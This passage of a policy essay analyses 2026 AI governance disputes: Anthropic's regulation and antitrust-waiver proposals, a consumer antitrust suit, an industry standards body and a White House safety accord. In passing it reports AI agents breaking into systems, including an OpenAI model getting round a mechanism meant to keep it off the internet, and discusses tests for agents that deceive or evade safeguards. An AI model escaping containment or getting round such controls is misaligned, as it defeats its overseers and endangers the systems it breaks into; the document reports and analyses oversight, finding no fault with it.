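Anthropic went ahead with its plans to go public. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine, but took this as a sign that it came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." That conclusion seems hasty, because staying private would not in itself make Claude any safer, and a listing could pay for safety research as well as faster development. The better argument is that public shareholders will press Anthropic to grow, and a promise to go slowly will be harder to keep when every delay affects the share price. The listing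 therefore gives outsiders a good reason to want the promise written into law, though it doesn't prove that Amodei's September proposal was a sales pitch.

### The June essay and its threshold

Amodei had asked for binding rules before the July break-ins, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It compared frontier models to aircraft, which an American agency must certify before they can fly. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now wanted a qualified third party to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay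 and planned to spend substantial money supporting it.

According to The Decoder, the proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer also had at least $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on research. A startup below both financial thresholds would have been exempt, however large its model was.

This is close to the opposite of what Mistral described. An incumbent that wanted to burden small competitors would have left out the financial test. The power to block releases would also have applied first to the companies with the most dangerous models, which in June included Anthropic. Anthropic soon faced a similar restriction when export controls forced it to suspend two models.

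The exemption is of limited use to a company that is trying to grow. Lawfare quotes Amodei defending an exemption for "smaller companies unlikely to produce frontier models", but Mistral intends to produce them. Once it had a large enough model and enough revenue, it would lose the exemption and need a testing programme that its American competitors had already built. Lawfare also notes that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions in similar laws free them from the costs. They may be right, since a large customer can require its suppliers to meet the standard even if the law does not.

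The power to block releases also creates a risk that has little to do with size. A government could use it for bad reasons, and a company with political allies in Washington may fare better than one based in Paris. Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Good protections would matter more to Mistral than to Anthropic, because a foreign company has fewer ways to challenge a decision.

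### The November essay

By November Amodei had combined these ideas into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first two develop what he had asked for in June, and the third would require others to do what Anthropic promised in September. By November Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

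He presented the principles as an early outline, and his summary includes no exemption for developers below a certain size. Most of the principles would still burden the leading companies more than those behind them. For example, a limit on AI systems that build their own successors would mainly affect companies whose systems are good enough to try. Risk assessments, however, take a fixed amount of work, which is a greater burden for a small company, and Anthropic has been writing them for some time. A bill without a size exemption would therefore give Mistral a fairer complaint than the June proposal did.

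Amodei also revised the plan's later steps. In the September version, companies were to coordinate with government support, but by November governments and industry were to govern the pace together, which partly answers Karpf. The third step was now explicitly about China, and Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiated. Those controls are meant to hold Chinese developers back, which makes them the clearest case in any of the three essays of a policy that handicaps particular competitors. However, they do not target French companies, and Amodei openly states his reason for them, which is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

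Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving the states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. A self-interested large developer would usually prefer a single national rule and legal protection for following it. Many small developers would too, because they can't easily keep track of fifty sets of state rules, though that matters less if the states exempt them. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both of Amodei's positions.

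Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If true, this would be the best available evidence about its motives, but he gave no figure there and instead linked to one of his posts on X. Mowshowitz was only partly convinced. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Revenue lost to a government-ordered suspension, for example, is not given up voluntarily.

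Anthropic's strategy is to adopt good safety practices and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He admitted that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. So by his own account, Anthropic's lead is good for safety. Someone who believes that can defend almost anything that protects the lead without feeling selfish, and outsiders may not be able to separate principle from commercial interest.

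Amodei wrote this about two months after Mistral's accusation, in an introduction where he defends Anthropic's strategy at length. He did not mention Mistral in it.

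## The request for an antitrust waiver, and American objections

Amodei proposed that AI companies agree on limits to progress, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. Knowing this, he asked in the same essay for an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. The request was unpopular. Some critics wanted no new AI rules and others wanted strict ones, but hardly any of them wanted the largest developers to have an exemption.

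### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including price fixing between competitors, and don't consider whether the price was fair. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason". A plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants may then point to a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

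An agreement among competitors to produce less works much like price fixing, because scarcity pushes prices up. An agreement to improve products more slowly has a similar effect, since customers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. The Justice Department made roughly this argument in 1969, when it accused the American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The car makers settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

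The AI companies' natural defence is that they would be slowing down for safety. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that engineers who undercut each other would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that defendants cannot escape the law by arguing that competition is harmful in their own industry. Karpf quotes Amodei as warning of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", an argument close to the engineers' that could fail in court even if he is right about the danger.

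Safety standards are easier to defend. Competitors in many industries write them together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason, because a common standard can help customers compare products and trust them. Courts are less lenient when companies use a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, who said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel conduit makers had no immunity from the Sherman Act. Mistral is accusing its competitors of something similar, although the plastic conduit maker in that case could point to a vote on a specific rule.

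AI companies can therefore probably agree on how to test whether an agent can escape, and warn each other about flaws they find, but they probably can't agree that nobody will release a better model before June. Amodei's phrase, limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", could describe a testing standard that happens to delay some models, if the emphasis is on "unchecked", or a restriction on output, if the emphasis is on "rate". The engineers' case would be a serious obstacle to a restriction on output.

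### What the companies asked for

Amodei's stated request was limited. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least" enabled them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

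Such a waiver might let engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI discuss a dangerous flaw with less fear of a lawsuit. But Amodei wanted the conversations to produce a limit on the pace of AI development, which the waiver would not obviously cover. If the companies agreed on such a limit, it would need separate legal permission.

Altman was less worried about the law. He said OpenAI would welcome a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence. He may have been referring only to the outside evaluators, and a company would not normally need an exemption to let them into its own offices.

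The idea of an exemption predated Amodei's essay. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies earlier in 2026 in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Congress had not enacted any exemption by mid-September.

In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have expanded their earlier request, or "narrow" and "broad" may be two people's descriptions of the same one. The difference matters to competitors. Mistral loses nothing when two American laboratories discuss a containment failure, but a general licence to coordinate could cover agreements on release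 dates, access prices, or which smaller companies may join the discussion.

### Objections from officials

President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation by 14 September. He described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why industry leaders would ask for rules that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he announced that he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few further details. His administration wanted American laboratories to stay ahead of China's, and most Republicans sided with him, Huamani reported.

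Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson made much the same accusation as Mistral in a speech at Georgetown University on 15 September, the day of Mistral's statement. When companies come to Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption", he said, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his view, they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, did not directly name Anthropic, and noted that Trump would set federal AI policy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* presents the speech as an attack on the companies' sincerity.

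Ferguson had a good reason to worry about combining a waiver with regulation. Companies that agree to hold back their products can lose customers to anyone outside the agreement who offers something better, and regulation that keeps outsiders away would remove that threat. The leading American developers would still have to worry about Mistral if they had only a waiver, and about each other if they had only regulation, but with both they might face little competition.

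But this argument works only if the regulations are barriers to entry, and that depends on the regulations he meant. Anthropic's June proposal exempted smaller developers, so it would have been a weak barrier to startups, though a stronger one to Mistral if the company grows as Mensch expects.

Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies asking for them, while Ferguson thought they would protect those companies. They could both be right only if they had different rules in mind. If strong regulation would bankrupt Anthropic, as Trump thought, it would be very strange for Anthropic to ask for it in order to gain a monopoly.

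By October the administration was calling the exemption request "moat-digging". A moat is investors' slang for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The term fits a licensing rule better than an antitrust waiver, which mostly lets the companies it covers stop competing with one another. Officials had a stronger case if the companies wanted a broad exemption, because a group with that much freedom could set terms for everyone else.

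Some opponents of the waiver were not against regulating AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who had co-sponsored a 2025 bill to require government testing of advanced AI, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He thought they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Wanting officials to test the models is consistent with refusing to let developers make decisions among themselves.

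### Sacks and the technology investors

David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, replied to the companies that they were free to slow down without a waiver or their preferred regulatory framework.

He was right about the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements, and a company that delays its own model for its own reasons has not made one. OpenAI acted on its own when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, and Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

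His reply does not address the companies' stated reason for wanting to coordinate. If each of three laboratories would rather see all three slow down than none, but would most like to be the only one that keeps going, each will keep going and all three will end up with a result that none of them wanted. The signatories of the July statement had described much the same problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

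Price fixers can make the same argument. No airline can raise its fares alone without losing passengers, and competition law exists partly to keep it that way. The AI companies' case differs because they claim the race endangers people who never bought the product. Governments usually deal with that kind of danger by setting a limit that everyone has to obey. If Congress limited how fast AI could improve, most of the reason for a waiver would disappear, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with their competitors.

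Other technology investors went further than Sacks, accusing Anthropic of wanting the authorities to preserve its lead over competitors. A waiver alone would do little to preserve that lead, because it would permit an agreement without forcing anyone to join, and OpenAI and Google would have to be willing to stay behind Anthropic. The accusation is stronger against mandatory rules, or against a private agreement that trailing companies accepted because they feared falling further behind. Investors are not neutral either, since someone who owns part of a young AI company may lose money if regulation slows it down. That interest is not a reason to dismiss the accusation, just as Amodei's shares in Anthropic are not a reason to dismiss his essay.

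### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay came out, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

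*Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the allegation that four direct competitors agreed to slow improvements to their products, and so restrained both output and quality. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, a court order against the agreement, and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove.

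The antitrust plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, which Musk accepted within about an hour and Altman accepted the same day. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 14 September Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun cooperating some weeks earlier.

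The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began before the essay. They point to the July statement, which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and to a working group of company representatives that they say had met regularly since then.

The plaintiffs have also used the waiver request against the companies. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they argue that Amodei's request showed he knew coordination was legally risky, and that the companies showed intent by carrying on without a waiver. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

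Asking for permission should not count heavily against a company, since the alternative is not to ask. Going ahead without permission is stronger evidence against the companies, but only if they went ahead with the part that needed it. Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators but named no slower rate, and Musk wrote only three words. A court may well conclude that the chief executives agreed the pace was too fast without agreeing to slow down. The working group is potentially more damaging, because nobody outside it knows what its members discussed. The companies have a real problem if the members compared release schedules, but comparing ways of containing agents would probably be proper safety cooperation.

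The harm is also hard to measure. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as for today's model. If the companies slow those improvements and charge the same price, subscribers get less for their money, and the plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a $20 monthly subscription would have bought a service worth $22 at current prices under full competition, the overcharge would be $2 a month, or $6 after trebling. To prove it, the plaintiffs would have to work out how good the models would have been without an agreement.

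The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet reached any product, because models take months to develop and they date the agreement to September. They argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies choose to invest in and release. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company that slows down by its own decision. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the filing did take a model away from subscribers, but it falls outside this objection if, as OpenAI said, the model had failed the company's own safety standards.

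They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, and would have had difficulty suing over it. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a campaign by American railways for laws that would hurt road hauliers, even if the railways' only purpose was to destroy their competitors. So even if Mistral's accusation were entirely true, the American companies probably would not have broken American competition law by lobbying. Rules designed to favour some companies over others may be bad policy, but it is up to legislators to reject them.

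The subscribers and Mistral also complain of different, and to some extent opposite, injuries. If the four leading companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, subscribers would lose and Mistral would gain, because its models would look better by comparison. The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of difference in 1986, when it held that a manufacturer could not recover damages for its competitors' conspiracy to raise prices, because it stood to gain from the higher prices. Mistral would have a grievance only if the agreement bound it too, or if the companies used their cooperation to exclude it. The lawsuit could therefore succeed completely without helping Mistral's case.

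The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies with the complaint, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. There was no settlement, and the court had not certified a class, so other subscribers had nothing to claim. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was set for 23 December.

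### Whether the companies need legal cover

The lawsuit is probably the best argument so far for a waiver. Amodei had said some safety conversations would need one, and less than a week after he published his essay, four subscribers sued the leading developers for triple damages. Even a weak case takes years and costs a lot of money, and cautious lawyers may tell a company to say nothing to its competitors. Everyone would be worse off if that kept OpenAI from warning Anthropic about a flaw that lets agents escape.

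Most antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several avenues with different degrees of protection and oversight. A 1984 law guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. It would help two companies that wanted to study containment together, but it was not meant for companies that want to restrict each other's separate research.

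The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. In principle, the act could give AI companies much of what they want without a new statute, under close government supervision. But the president would have to want the agreement, and Trump had just called the whole effort a conspiracy.

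The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, surveyed a politically varied group of antitrust experts on whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether such an agreement needs special protection. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but the agencies should give guidance. Hardly anyone wanted a special statute, and nobody thought safety should excuse everything.

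Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One stressed that the replies should be prompt, and warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel conduit makers had done. Another also preferred letters to an exemption but wished for more confidence in the current agencies. A third opposed any exemption but admitted that without one, the fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation.

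One respondent objected that agencies and courts lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against greater safety, and that the 1978 engineers' case arguably forbids them from doing so. The respondent also warned that other companies would soon ask for the same treatment in the name of other good causes, but still favoured guidance, partly because an agency can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

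A guidance letter from the Justice Department describes only what the department intends to do, a limit that matters a good deal after *Buist*. The letter may help persuade a judge that the companies acted reasonably, but it doesn't stop four subscribers from suing. Only Congress can take away the public's right to sue, which is why the companies have reason to want an exemption and why others should be careful about granting it.

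*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for AI safety talks to use until "real leadership arrives in Washington". "Ruse" seems too strong for a request that Amodei published under his own name and in which he explained the legal problem. The proposed structure is harder for the companies to answer. If it lets engineers hold the necessary conversations while protecting competition, a company that still insists on a broad exemption should explain what else it wants to discuss.

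A sensible compromise would protect specified exchanges, such as reports of escapes and testing methods, and leave prices, release dates and speed limits to ordinary antitrust law. It would also let any serious developer take part, including Mistral. Amodei would get roughly the narrow waiver he asked for in September, but not the power to agree with competitors on how fast the industry moves.

### Rules from the government, or none

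Trump and the investors who accused Anthropic of freezing the ranking objected to both the slowdown and the exemption. Ferguson was more cautious, but he too treated the regulations the companies wanted as a threat to competition. These critics want the companies to keep competing.

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were making AI more dangerous, and called the current race between a few lightly regulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he objected that Amodei asked only for rules that favoured Anthropic, and predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

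The complaint about advantage is partly fair, because a company that has already paid for a testing programme will spend less than its competitors to comply with a testing law. But if that were enough to condemn a rule, no company could adopt a good practice and then recommend it, and the most careless company would always have the best claim to be heard. Karpf's "only" is also too strong, because Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government block Anthropic's own models.

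Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission before Ferguson, made a similar argument to Karpf's. On 4 October she dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, and called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wanted Congress to help regulate AI. One of the Chamber's respondents also opposed an exemption and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first.

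Ferguson and Khan have both led the Federal Trade Commission, and both distrust what the companies want, but Khan's advice would mean more rules for Anthropic and Mistral, while Ferguson's would mean fewer. Either could endorse Mistral's sentence of 15 September, because it condemns regulation designed to favour incumbents but leaves open whether the remedy is different regulation or none.

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics thought it was too reckless rather than too eager for restrictions. In November a public statement called it "not a safe AI company". In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision is better evidence for Karpf's prediction about revised proposals than anything in his essay. It is also a reason to prefer laws to voluntary commitments, since Anthropic cannot drop a law when its competitors get too close.

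## Joint oversight plans and the White House accord

The AI companies began arranging joint oversight of themselves without waiting for an antitrust waiver. On 15 September, the day of Mistral's statement, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the most powerful models. Two weeks later, all three signed a safety accord at the White House, along with three other American companies. Mistral belongs to neither group, so it is reasonable to check both for the favouritism it alleged.

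### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The idea comes from finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. It can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the law requires most of them to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

Lawfare traces the AI version to April, when one of its contributors suggested a federally supervised organisation of the same kind. Google took up the idea in June. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States in July to set up such a body. OpenAI later said the three companies' plan originated in his proposal.

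Developers would at first submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether an agent tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

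Hassabis expected most of the money to come from the industry, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board. The independent members would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and would sit with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

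This plan would probably have exempted Mistral in September but might have covered it later. A model would count as frontier if it scored high enough on the body's benchmarks, and weaker models from startups or universities would be exempt. The body would also update the thresholds as AI improved, which favors companies that are behind. If Mistral took a year to match the models of July 2026, it might still be exempt, even though its agents could by then do what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. An incumbent that wanted to burden its competitors would have kept the threshold fixed so that they would reach it as their models improved.

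Open-weight developers have better grounds for complaint. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover open and closed models alike, and he warned Axios that within 18 months open-source models might have dangerous capabilities that no government could control. He stressed that the leading companies' closed models would be dangerous too. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw after release, but Mistral can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testers would therefore have good reason to be stricter with Mistral, which would benefit Google, whose Gemini models are closed. This disadvantage isn't evidence that the plan was rigged, because the safety concern is real, but it would make the open-source seats on the board important to Mistral.

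The membership fee could also matter, but Hassabis gave no formula for it. Suppose the body costs $200 million a year and has four members, three with annual revenue of $50 billion each and one with $1 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $50 million, which is 0.1% of a large member's revenue and 5% of the small one's. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the small member pays about $1.3 million.

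Critics were more worried about who would control the tests. Fortune (2026) noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren had repeatedly criticised FINRA itself over whose interests it served. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but those representatives can also develop conflicts of interest.

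Nguyen and colleagues recommended that no money from AI companies go into defining what "safe" means. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND, ran the evaluations. That would largely answer Mistral's complaint, because a company with no say in the standard can't easily use it against a competitor, even if it pays for the equipment. Hassabis's plan is weaker on this point. The leading developers would advise on the first tests, and only once the body had enough expertise would it write its own and keep them hidden from the developers.

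### The private version

The three companies' leaders originally wanted a body with public authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favoured an American-led system that could certify compliance and limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a FINRA-style proposal, which the White House was reviewing in July. As late as 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation".

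The companies didn't get their public body, as a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September they were going ahead "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch the body, whose name is tentative, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this, or whether a smaller or foreign developer could join. Hassabis's essay comes closest to a membership rule, since he wanted frontier status to be open to any organisation whose models met the benchmarks.

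Without the government, the body would have no outside supervisor. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Sanders objected to this, saying that people needed "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards". But a private body also can't keep Mistral's models out of the American market. The federal version, which most reformers would have preferred, was more dangerous for a French competitor because it could have turned a failed test into a ban.

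The companies first asked for a public supervisor, which is some evidence of good faith. Mensch could answer that an incumbent should want a compulsory test that the leading developers pay for and the state enforces. But Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to take that test before almost anyone else, and their models would have been the most likely to fail it.

### Whether Mistral was answering the announcement

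Mistral's statement and OpenAI's announcement came out on the same day, but nothing links them directly. AFP described the statement as a reaction amid growing American calls to slow down and regulate AI, and reported the new body separately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) went online just before 8 pm Paris time, so Mistral may well have written its statement before the announcement.

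Mistral could still have had Hassabis's original proposal in mind. It had been public for two months, and he had briefed European officials on it beforehand. It also fits the accusation better than the self-regulatory body OpenAI described on 15 September, because Mistral complained of companies promoting regulation and Hassabis had proposed a compulsory test for the American market.

### The accord of 29 September

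On 14 September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

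Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults it finds.
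3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The layers make sense when applied to OpenAI's July break-in. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) recalls that OpenAI had a mechanism for keeping the model off the internet, and the model got round it. An internal team or an auditor who had tried to defeat the mechanism first might have found the hole. The board committee addresses a different weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. An independent committee would give such warnings a better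 chance of reaching directors who don't run the company.

As Mascellino describes them, the layers specify who should check the controls but not how good the controls must be. An auditor would largely be measuring a company against its own rules. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, so for now they will write the standards their auditors apply.

The structure would cost a newcomer more than it costs the signatories. A startup whose board consists of founders and investors would have to recruit independent directors. However, the accord does not apply to most startups, because it covers only frontier developers. Deutscher noted that the accord cost the signatories little because they already followed several of the practices. A law requiring the same practices would therefore cost their competitors more.

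So far the accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law, but set no date. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

By 20 November legislators had made more demanding proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California had announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, had released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum for AI laws. Independent monitors would be a stronger check than the accord's auditors, and California could require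 them without the companies' consent.

### Who was invited

All six companies are American. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher mentions an invitation to Mistral or any other foreign developer. They may still have been invited, but Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, so inviting a French company would have been surprising. Nationality was not the only criterion, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either. Nvidia did, although it mainly sells chips and Huang had called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" two weeks earlier.

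Mistral loses no legal rights by being outside the accord, and it can hire an auditor and appoint a board committee without anyone's permission. Missing the meetings is a greater loss, because if Congress ever turns the accord into law, it will probably start from the standards the six companies have written there. Trump also told reporters he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee, which might give outsiders another way to take part, depending on whom he appoints.

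### A limit on capability

The accord did not limit how capable a model may be. The signatories could agree on a capability limit that each company may exceed only after showing that its safeguards are adequate.

They would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

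Mistral should prefer such a limit to the other arrangements, because it would be a ceiling that holds back the leaders first. Perplexity is also easy to measure, since a tester only has to run the model over a fixed text. The safeguards are a bigger worry for a newcomer. The first company to pass a limit would in effect set the standard for adequate safeguards, and later ones might have to match its spending. If companies set the limit by agreement, a developer that stayed out would not have to obey it, and the companies that joined would still face the competition-law problem.

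Perplexity would be a poor measure of danger, though. It shows only how well a model predicts text, and developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

An agent that has learned in this way to break into computers may be no better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its agents became more dangerous. This gap is serious because agents caused the summer's incidents. The companies would also have selfish reasons to disagree about the measure, since whichever is ahead would lose the most from a ceiling, and that is a good reason to let somebody else choose the measure.

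### The fear of a closed club

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar accusation two days before Mistral did. He wrote that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the companies he criticised, so he has the same interest in the matter as Mensch.

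As of early December, the voluntary commitments bound only the companies that made them. Cohere and Mistral did not have to pay for an audit or delay a release, and they could sell to any customer who found the signatories too slow. Cartels usually profit by giving their customers less, but the accord did not require any company to hold back a product.

The reply also suggests that the signatories gave up little. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the accord, and Anthropic had already dropped a voluntary promise in February.

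Outsiders could still come under pressure later without a new law, because a bank or a government department might buy only from suppliers that the new body's auditors had approved. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", which would be worth more to the companies that had it if others couldn't get it. Nguyen and colleagues feared nearly the opposite, that few people at home or abroad would have reason to honour an industry certificate. They expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards. If they are right about Brussels, Mistral has little to fear from the certificate in Europe, but if it does become valuable there, Mistral will need to be able to earn it on the same terms as Google.

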